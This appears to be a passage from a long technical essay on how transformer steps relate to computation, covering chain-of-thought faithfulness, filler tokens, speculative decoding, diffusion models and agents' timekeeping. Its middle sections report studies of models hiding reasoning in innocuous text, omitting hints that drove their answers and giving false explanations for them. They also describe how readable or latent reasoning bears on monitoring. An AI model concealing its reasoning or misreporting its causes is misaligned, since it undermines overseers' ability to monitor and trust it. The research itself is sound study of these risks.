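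These theorems are all about networks whose weights a mathematician could choose by hand. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, a Lag system reads the first two symbols of the string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. The translation has 2,027 rules. With a suitable prompt and no randomness in the sampling, Gemini applied all of them correctly.

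So Gemini can run any program if an outer loop keeps feeding it the front of the string and adding its output to the end. In this setup the model continues from the start of the string, whereas chatbots normally continue from the most recent tokens. The simulation is also very slow. When the string has ten symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the left takes 20 rule applications, and moving it one place to the right takes 840. Each symbol is two tokens long, so a step to the right takes at least 1,680 tokens. A token therefore doesn't correspond to a step of the Turing machine, or even to a step of the Lag system, which takes at least two tokens.

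### What a proof of existence leaves open

Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that the same loop can run any program with a lookup table of short sequences, up to four symbols long, in place of the neural network. The ability to run any program therefore comes largely from the loop and the growing string, and is little evidence of what the model has learned.

In a follow-up paper, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, which turns the symbols of a Lag system into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. For networks above a certain size, they could find codebooks that let the network follow all 1,857 rules of a slightly smaller universal system. This resembles the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, in which a flexible translation made it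 possible to match random models to an algorithm.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't add to what it can compute. They also argue that an inherent limit on computing power can't explain why a model fails a reasoning test. Both points hold if the text can be as long as necessary and any encoding is allowed. Ordinary use of a model meets neither condition, so the theorem doesn't predict whether the model will answer an ordinary question correctly.

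Merrill and Sabharwal say that their constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. For parity, the gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn is large. Transformers with enough precision can compute it without writing any steps, since one layer is enough to count the 1s. Yet *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes earlier findings that transformers which learn parity fail on lengths they haven't seen in training. Amiri and colleagues note that in practice transformers seem to need written steps for parity and multiplication, although both are in TC⁰. So written steps can help transformers learn, as well as giving them more serial depth.

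### When the steps have to be real

The theorems provide an argument for supervising models by reading their reasoning, as some researchers hope to do. If a problem needs a longer chain of operations than one pass allows, and a model reliably solves new cases of it, then intermediate results must have gone through the text, and a reader can see something the model needed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, attributes to Baker and others the weaker view that reasoning can be useful for spotting dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly.

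The opposing view is that written reasoning is text like any other. Pretraining and rewards for correct final answers don't directly encourage a model to describe its forward passes accurately. If the model can solve a problem in a single pass, the text may not reflect the computation at all. Even when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, they don't have to be readable. The parity machine would work just as well if it wrote "cat" for 1 and "dog" for 0. Young cites research by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid their reasoning in text that looked ordinary.

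These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first applies to long chains of dependent steps and the second mostly to everything else. Which steps the answer depends on matters for any given text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) distinguishes individual steps whose underlying computation leads on to the answer from those the model writes down even though its answer depends mainly on what came earlier.

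### Whether models mention what drove their answers

One way to check written reasoning is to add something to the prompt that can change the model's answer, then see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer, some of which played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that played on the tendency to agree, the share was 53.9% across all models.

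The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

These omissions are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the reasoning to reveal every influence, but they don't refute the argument from serial depth. The hint is in the prompt, so the model can attend to it directly when writing its answer, and the hint's influence need not pass through the reasoning.

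Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the cause into the reasoning itself. They asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose an item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein. Then they started the model's reasoning with a sentence about leaving that item out. The reason was either extreme (Einstein was human, and "I hate human") or plausible (pseudoscientists had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why the item was missing. These are the averages over the 50 lists, with 100 samples for each:

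| Model | Item in list, no insertion | Item in list, extreme reason | Item in list, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The written reasoning can clearly change the answer. But "I must avoid Einstein" works like an instruction, and a model could follow an instruction without depending on the ordinary steps of its reasoning. The last two columns cover the model's later explanation. In this experiment, the reasoning was a better guide than the explanation because it contained the true cause.

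Hao and colleagues regard the false explanations as concealment, and they found that directions associated with deception were active in the hidden states. Some of the cases may have a simpler explanation. People who leave Einstein off a list and have to say why usually give a reason to do with science, so a model that continues text as a person would write it would do the same.

### Whether changing the steps changes the answer

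A stricter test is to change the steps and see what happens, as with the third state of the parity machine. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) first cut off three models' reasoning after every sentence and forced an answer. They kept only cases where the reasoning had substantially changed the model's confidence. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, confidence typically made one large jump, 4.6 times the size of the next largest. They call the sentence that caused this jump the commitment boundary. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

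They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, adding or subtracting up to 5. These are the shares of runs in which the answer stayed the same:

| Numbers altered | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The steps up to the boundary clearly matter. Scalena and colleagues call the later ones "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the answer, but the table doesn't quite support that. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, even though the correct earlier steps were still in the context. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so it would look useless in the test where the text was cut off, but it could have changed the answer if it had found a mistake.

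Altering the text can also give misleading evidence about whether a model relies on a step. The model may silently correct a wrong number and still give the same answer, even though it normally relies on that step. Conversely, a wrong number may disrupt a model that would otherwise have ignored the step. Unlike an edit in the parity machine, which has only one possible meaning, an edit to ordinary text is open to interpretation by the model.

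The steps matter more for some questions than for others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one mostly about recalling facts and one about harder, graduate-level science. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states at each point in the reasoning. They also gave another model the text up to that point and asked whether the text indicated an answer yet.

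On the easier questions, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the beginning, long before the text showed it. On the harder ones, the probe and the text tended to become better guides to the answer at a similar pace. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means they are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, that model wrote some of its reasoning after the probe could already predict the answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

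This is roughly what the argument from serial depth predicts, although nobody has shown that the harder questions exceed the depth of a forward pass. Changes of mind in the text, such as "wait, that's wrong", also appeared mostly in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, but Boppana and colleagues found that the two did not consistently occur at the same points.

### Carrying the one

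Written and internal steps can be compared directly in addition, because the correct intermediate results are known. To add 47 and 38, for example, one adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1 to the next column. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how the open model Olmo-3-7B handles carries after each stage of its post-training: training on example responses, on preferences, and on rewards for correct answers.

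Probes could read the carries from the hidden states with similar accuracy in the first and last versions, but changing the carries in those states rarely had the right effect. Dalton swapped parts of the hidden states between pairs of problems with opposite carries, using a method that learns which part to swap. The answer changed correctly in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the last. Copying whole hidden states at chosen places failed in all 64 attempts. The model may still have internal carries, stored in a more scattered form than these methods assume.

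The written steps were easier to connect with the answer. Dalton blocked attention to one piece of the reasoning at a time and measured how much the predictions for later pieces or the answer changed. Pieces that used a carry mattered more in the later two versions than in the first, while pieces that repeated the problem or formatted the text mattered little in all three. Dalton also let each version continue from reasoning written by the others. All three were more accurate with the last version's reasoning than with reasoning from the other two, so the improvement was in the text that the model wrote.

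Relying more on the text didn't always make the model more accurate. The version trained on preferences was about as sensitive to written carries as the final version, but its accuracy did not improve in the same way. A model can follow its written steps closely and still get the wrong answer if the steps are wrong.

Written words can also follow the computation more loosely. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had Qwen3-14B imagine the scene described by a caption. They compared its hidden states with those of a network given the actual images, checking whether the same scenes were similar in both. Agreement was 0.410 when the model's hidden states were averaged over the generated text and 0.184 when they were averaged over the prompt. It rose as the text went from repeating the prompt to recalling facts and describing the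 scene, and Wang and colleagues call the words an interpretable trace of the computation. That seems fair for the broad phases of a text, but they didn't test whether any particular word had an effect.

### Dots instead of words

If written steps help only by carrying results forward, meaningless tokens should not help. Li and colleagues describe an early experiment by Wei and others that fits this prediction. They had a model write one dot for each token it would have needed to solve the problem, and it did no better than when it answered directly.

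In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman found an exception. They trained small transformers on two artificial problems, one of which was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The transformers could solve the problems with dots in place of reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. They learned to use the dots only with specially designed training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that some recent general-purpose models also solved more mathematics problems without written reasoning if the prompt contained filler tokens or repeated the problem.

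Dots can help without adding serial depth. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Even with a thousand dots, an 80-layer model's longest chain of computation is 80 layers. But each dot adds a position with its own hidden states, so the network can do more work in parallel. It could check different triples at different dots and combine the results in a later layer. Dots would not help in the same way with the five-object shuffles, where each result depends on the one before.

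Filler tokens are the clearest evidence that text can help a model without describing anything the model does. A sentence in ordinary reasoning that looks like a step might also help mainly because it adds token positions for the model to compute at.

### Reasoning without writing

Developers can also lengthen the chain without adding text, for example by running the input through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. A network with 20 layers that runs them four times has a serial depth of 80 layers. Belinda Li, who led the experiments on shuffled objects, told MIT that adding layers in place of written tokens could let transformers combine more moves in groups.

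Another way is to skip the token and feed the last layer's hidden state straight back in as the next input. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies two systems that work like this, COCONUT and CODI. It describes each hidden step as

hₜ = f(h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, x, εₜ)

where x is the problem and εₜ stands for any random influence. Like a written token, each hidden step returns a result to the first layer. It can carry far more information, since a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, compared with 17 for a token. To find out what a step does, researchers can replace hₜ with another value and let the later steps run on from there, which is the same kind of test as editing a written state of the parity machine. The difference is that nobody can read the steps without special tools.

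The argument that hard problems force intermediate results into the text doesn't apply to such a model, because it can carry those results forward in its hidden steps. The text is still the full state if the hidden steps involve no randomness, since the program can recompute them from the text, just as it can rebuild the cache. If they do involve randomness, part of the state may be missing from the text. For example, a chatbot playing twenty questions could pick an object at random in its hidden steps and keep it there for the rest of the game, and the visible text would not determine which object it had picked.

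## How token steps relate to time in the story and time on the clock

When a transformer writes out the states of the parity machine, each token is one step of that machine. In ordinary text it is less clear what a token is a step of. The phrase "time step" can refer to four different orders:

- Text order: the position of each token in the text.
- Story order: when the events in the text happen.
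- Writing order: when a human author wrote each word.
- Machine order: when the hardware computes each token.

The first three nearly coincide when somebody types a live commentary on a football match. In most other texts they come apart.

### Time in the story

"Ten years later" takes three tokens, so each token covers more than three years. If a novelist spends a page of 500 tokens on one second of a fight, each token covers two thousandths of a second. The story moves about 50 billion times faster per token in the first case. A flashback moves the story backwards while the tokens continue forwards. "Seven is a prime number" covers no story time.

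Physical simulations can also use unequal time steps, but the program sets the length of each one. A program that follows a comet may advance it by a week at a time when it is far from the Sun and by an hour when it is near, and it uses the length of each step to compute how far the comet moves. A token has no set length, so a reader has to infer from the words how much time has passed in the story, and the words often leave this unclear.

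The length of a passage is also a poor guide to how long its events seem to last. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, wrote pairs of passages with nearly equal word counts about events of equal duration, and asked which event felt longer to the character. In one pair, Emily spends an evening at home either doing chores or watching the ceiling fan spin. In pairs like this, people chose the uneventful version 70% of the time, and 14 language models chose it 84% of the time on average. Token counts can't explain these answers. The models were probably drawing on what people write about dull evenings. As in the studies of simulated survey participants, the models exaggerated the human effect.

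### The order in which people write

The order of words in a text may be very different from the order in which people wrote them. An author may write the last paragraph of an essay first, cut the opening and change a word in the middle a month later. Scientists often write the abstract last, although it comes first in the paper. A hash can appear before the text it was computed from. The training data usually contains only the finished version, so a model learns the order in which people read the text.

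A rollout that produces an essay may not simulate how an essay is written. After 40 tokens, the state of the rollout is the first 40 tokens of an essay. A reader of a real essay also reaches a point where they have read only the first 40 tokens, but its author may never have had a draft that looked like that. Rollouts could therefore match finished essays perfectly without any intermediate state matching a stage of the writing. The analogy fits chat logs better, because people write the second message after the first and in response to it.

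### Time on the machine

The tokens of a prompt are in sequence, but the hardware can process them in parallel because all of them are available from the start. It computes the first layer at every position, then the second layer at every position, and so on. If a prompt and its answer each have 1,000 tokens, one pass can process the whole prompt and give the probabilities for the answer's first token. The answer's other 999 tokens then take one pass each.

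Each of these passes does roughly the same amount of computation. The usual estimate is two operations per parameter, because the network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, whether the token is the word that completes "So long and thanks for all the" or the first digit of the answer to a hard multiplication. For models that use only some of their parameters at each token, the estimate counts only those.

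The estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare the new token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, this computation equals the rest at about 30,000 tokens. Later tokens therefore take more computation than earlier ones, but at any given position the amount doesn't depend on how hard the token is.

The same number of operations can take different amounts of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on consumer hardware. That is 20, 40 or 100 milliseconds per token, for what could be the same text.

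### Speculative decoding

A large model doesn't need a separate pass for each token. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small draft model first writes a few tokens one at a time. The large model can then check them all in a single pass because, like the tokens in a prompt, they are already available.

The check goes from left to right. If the large model gives a drafted token the probability p and the draft model gave it q, the program accepts the token with probability

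min(1, p/q)

At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability

max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σᵧ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

The replacement is therefore always a token that the draft model underrated. Suppose only three tokens can follow "So long and thanks for":

| Token | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
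|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| your | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "all" too often, so the program rejects two in seven of those proposals, or 20% of all proposals. The draft model gave "the" and "your" probabilities that were each 0.1 too low, so each word gets half of the replacements. The resulting probabilities exactly match the large model's.

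*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short proof that this works with any draft model. The probability that the program drafts a token and accepts it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals the smaller of p and q. Replacements add max(0, p − q), bringing the total to p. Because this is true at every position, it is true of whole texts. A bad draft model makes the program slower but doesn't change the probability of any text.

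What does change is the number of passes. According to *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), a draft of K tokens yields between 1 and K + 1 new tokens for one pass of the large model. The extra token is available when the program accepts the whole draft, since the same pass also gives the probabilities for the next position. If every drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, the average number of new tokens per pass is

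(1 − a^(K+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8, as in the example, and drafts of four tokens, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average, so a text of 100 tokens takes about 30 passes instead of 100. With a = 0.5, it takes about 52.

The program accepts more drafted tokens on some kinds of text than on others. In tests of Qwen3-8B in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), the program accepted an average of about 4.7 drafted tokens per check on programming problems, 3.8 on mathematics and 0.7 on questions in many languages. Predictable text therefore needs fewer passes of the large model.

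Nobody could tell from any number of finished texts whether the program had used this method. The states and the transition rule are the same either way, so on the text reading it is the same simulation. Yet with this method a single forward pass may produce five tokens or one. This is strong evidence that a step of the text is not a forward pass or any other fixed amount of computation. Getting from one token to the next takes some computation, but the transition rule doesn't determine how much.

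The argument depends on the exact replacement rule. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a simpler version is also widely used, in which the program draws the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities. In the example above, this would raise the probability of "all" from 0.5 to 0.6. The draft model then affects the text as well as the speed, so the simulation has a slightly different transition rule.

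### Writing several tokens at once

Some models predict several tokens in one pass. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) describes Medusa, which adds extra outputs to a large model, each for a different future position. The program normally treats these predictions as a draft and checks them, so the text still grows by the same rule.

Without the check, the program would make mistakes, because it draws each token without knowing what it drew for the others. Suppose half of all texts continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles". Even with the right probabilities for each position, the program would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

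Diffusion language models can fill in a text out of order, rather than from left to right. They start with a row of blanks. Each pass predicts tokens for all the blanks, the program fills some of them in, and the next pass uses these as context. A time step is one pass, and the state is a text with gaps. The last sentence may be complete while the second is still blank.

Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) uses between 32 and 128 passes, whatever the length of the text. With 64 passes, a text of 100 tokens takes as many steps as one of 1,000. Each step takes more computation, though, because it covers the whole text. By the estimate of two operations per parameter, 64 passes over 1,000 positions take 64 times as many operations as writing the tokens one by one with a cache. The diffusion model can still finish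 sooner, since the hardware does much of this work in parallel. On a set of software repairs, the commercial diffusion model Mercury wrote 2,169 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B wrote 305. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a rough comparison of the methods.

Probability theory doesn't favour either order. For any two tokens,

P(first) × P(second | first) = P(second) × P(first | second)

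A perfect diffusion model that filled in one blank at a time would therefore give every text the same probability as a perfect left-to-right model. The essay's argument that the right next-token probabilities give the right probabilities for whole texts also applies to filling in blanks. The left-to-right steps are part of how a text is generated and can't be inferred from the finished text. Real diffusion models, however, fill in several blanks per pass, and they make errors like "New Angeles" if they fill in too many at once.

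*SDAR* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It converts an ordinary language model into one that writes blocks of 4 to 64 tokens from left to right and uses diffusion within each block. In one version, each pass fills in every position where the model's confidence is above a threshold, and always at least one. A block of 16 tokens can therefore take anywhere from one pass, if all of it is easy, to 16, if all of it is hard.

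| Method | What one pass does | New tokens per pass | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | predicts the next token | 1 | left to right |
| Speculative decoding | checks a draft of K tokens | 1 to K + 1 | left to right |
| Diffusion | fills in blanks anywhere in the text | varies | any |
| Diffusion in blocks | fills in blanks in the current block | 1 to the size of the block | left to right between blocks, any within them |

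When a model generates text in blocks, the text reading still works if each block counts as one step, because the text completed so far is an ordinary beginning of a text. With pure diffusion, the simulation needs a different target. The intermediate states could simulate somebody completing a crossword, but not somebody reading or telling a story.

### When the text stands still

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes agents with separate counters for layers, tokens and switches between writing and tool use. Farid also used three clocks, but one of them tracked training instead of tool use. In Pakniyat's description, tokens appear at a nearly constant rate while the model is writing. When the model writes a request for a tool, generation stops while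 the tool runs, and the software then adds the result to the context all at once.

A one-second search and a six-hour test can each add ten tokens. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took between 54% and 73% of an agent's running time, depending on the model.

The world can change during a pause while the text stays the same. For example, a share price in the context may be right when the tool returns it and wrong an hour later. The text determines the model's probabilities for the next token, but whether the model should look up the price again also depends on how much time has passed. Developers can add a timestamp to the text. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds the elapsed time into the model as a hidden number. The visible text is then no longer the whole state, because the same text can give different probabilities for the next token after different delays.

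### Whether models can tell how much time has passed

A model could in principle use its tokens as a clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models infer elapsed time from the amount of text:

time in seconds = number of tokens × seconds per token

The second factor is roughly constant while a model writes on the same hardware. For the user's messages it can take almost any value, because a user can spend an hour on five words or paste in a page in a second.

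To test the idea, researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. Some versions included token counts or timestamps. Some of the timestamps were deliberately set to show that the shorter response had taken longer, which made it the correct answer.

| Information in the prompt | Four ordinary models | Two reasoning models |
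|---|---|---|
| The two responses only | 67–91% right | 88–92% right |
| Token counts | 93–100% | 100% |
| Timestamps at odds with length | 27–83% | 98–99% |
| Timestamps at odds with length, and token counts | 13–49% | 94–99% |

The models clearly associate longer text with more time, and the ordinary ones often did so even when the timestamps contradicted it. But the first two versions of the prompt stated that the same model had written both responses at a constant speed, so the models could answer mostly by comparing lengths. They were also judging responses they hadn't written. The experiment therefore shows that the models have learned that longer text takes longer to generate, but not that they keep track of time while they write.

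In a second experiment, models shortened their answers by an average of 5.5% to 10.6% when the user was in a hurry, but they may have taken "quickly" to mean "briefly". A third experiment used a game in which the model had to find a bomb before it went off. Some models wrote less as the deadline approached, but the game displayed the remaining time at every step, so they didn't have to estimate it.

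Models do much worse when the question is about their own running time. Garikaparthi asked four models how long they would take on 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times too long. In 11 pairs of tasks, the task labelled harder took less time, and GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two. When asked after finishing, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. Its whole answer was in the context by then, so it either didn't use the number of tokens or greatly underestimated its speed.

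These models are old now, and newer agents can do much better when they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents that could check the time to work on tasks for a set period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the set time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Astra was on time in some runs because it waited. In 14 of 158 runs with readable timestamps, it seemed to have finished the task and then ran a command to pause.

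In one run, the prompt asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, then wrote that it was checking in order to keep to the 75 seconds. At its usual speed of about 80 tokens per second, it had written almost 50,000 tokens by then, but it had evidently not used them to track the time.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the full record in the context, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of the accuracy seems to have come from reading timestamps.

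This is an imperfect test of whether agents count tokens, because the researchers also removed the hidden reasoning, which can be most of what a model writes when it answers a question. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from questions of this kind. On the other tasks, the three agents were off by factors of only 1.4 to 2.0. In an earlier study of 200 runs per system, the number of events in the visible record correlated with the running time slightly more strongly than the agents' own reports did (0.91 against 0.86 in one system and 0.52 against 0.48 in the other). The agents may well have been judging by the length of the record, but we can't confirm this from the study.

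A model that knows how much time has passed may also not know what to do about it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations for 76 situations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks about it again. They gave each conversation three versions with different delays, and people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the three versions were identical to the models, which did about as well as guessing (50%). With timestamps, no model agreed with people more than 65% of the time. To do well, a model also has to know that share prices go out of date within minutes while the radius of the Earth stays the same. Further training on such cases helped, so models can probably learn this.

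### What token order has in common with time

In ordinary generation, token order has a direction. The program adds tokens to the end of the text and doesn't remove them. Even in speculative decoding, it discards rejected drafts before they become part of the text. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, as later events depend on earlier events, so we can find out what would have happened if an earlier token had been different by changing it and running the model again.

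Token steps don't have a uniform duration, either in the story or on the machine. They also have no fixed scale, because the size of a token depends on the vocabulary. The title of Einstein's paper would take fewer tokens if the vocabulary had more German words. Someone who halves a one-day time step in a simulation of the Moon gets steps of half a day, and should get nearly the same orbit. Splitting a token in two doesn't give two steps of half the duration, because a token has no duration of its own.

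There is some evidence that the token isn't the natural unit inside the network. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) reports that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 implicitly represent a sentence as a function of continuous time. This "time" is position along the sentence, not clock time.

Token steps are more like chess moves than seconds. Move 20 follows move 19 and depends on it, but we can't tell from the move number whether the game has lasted one minute or, if the players send their moves by post, two years.
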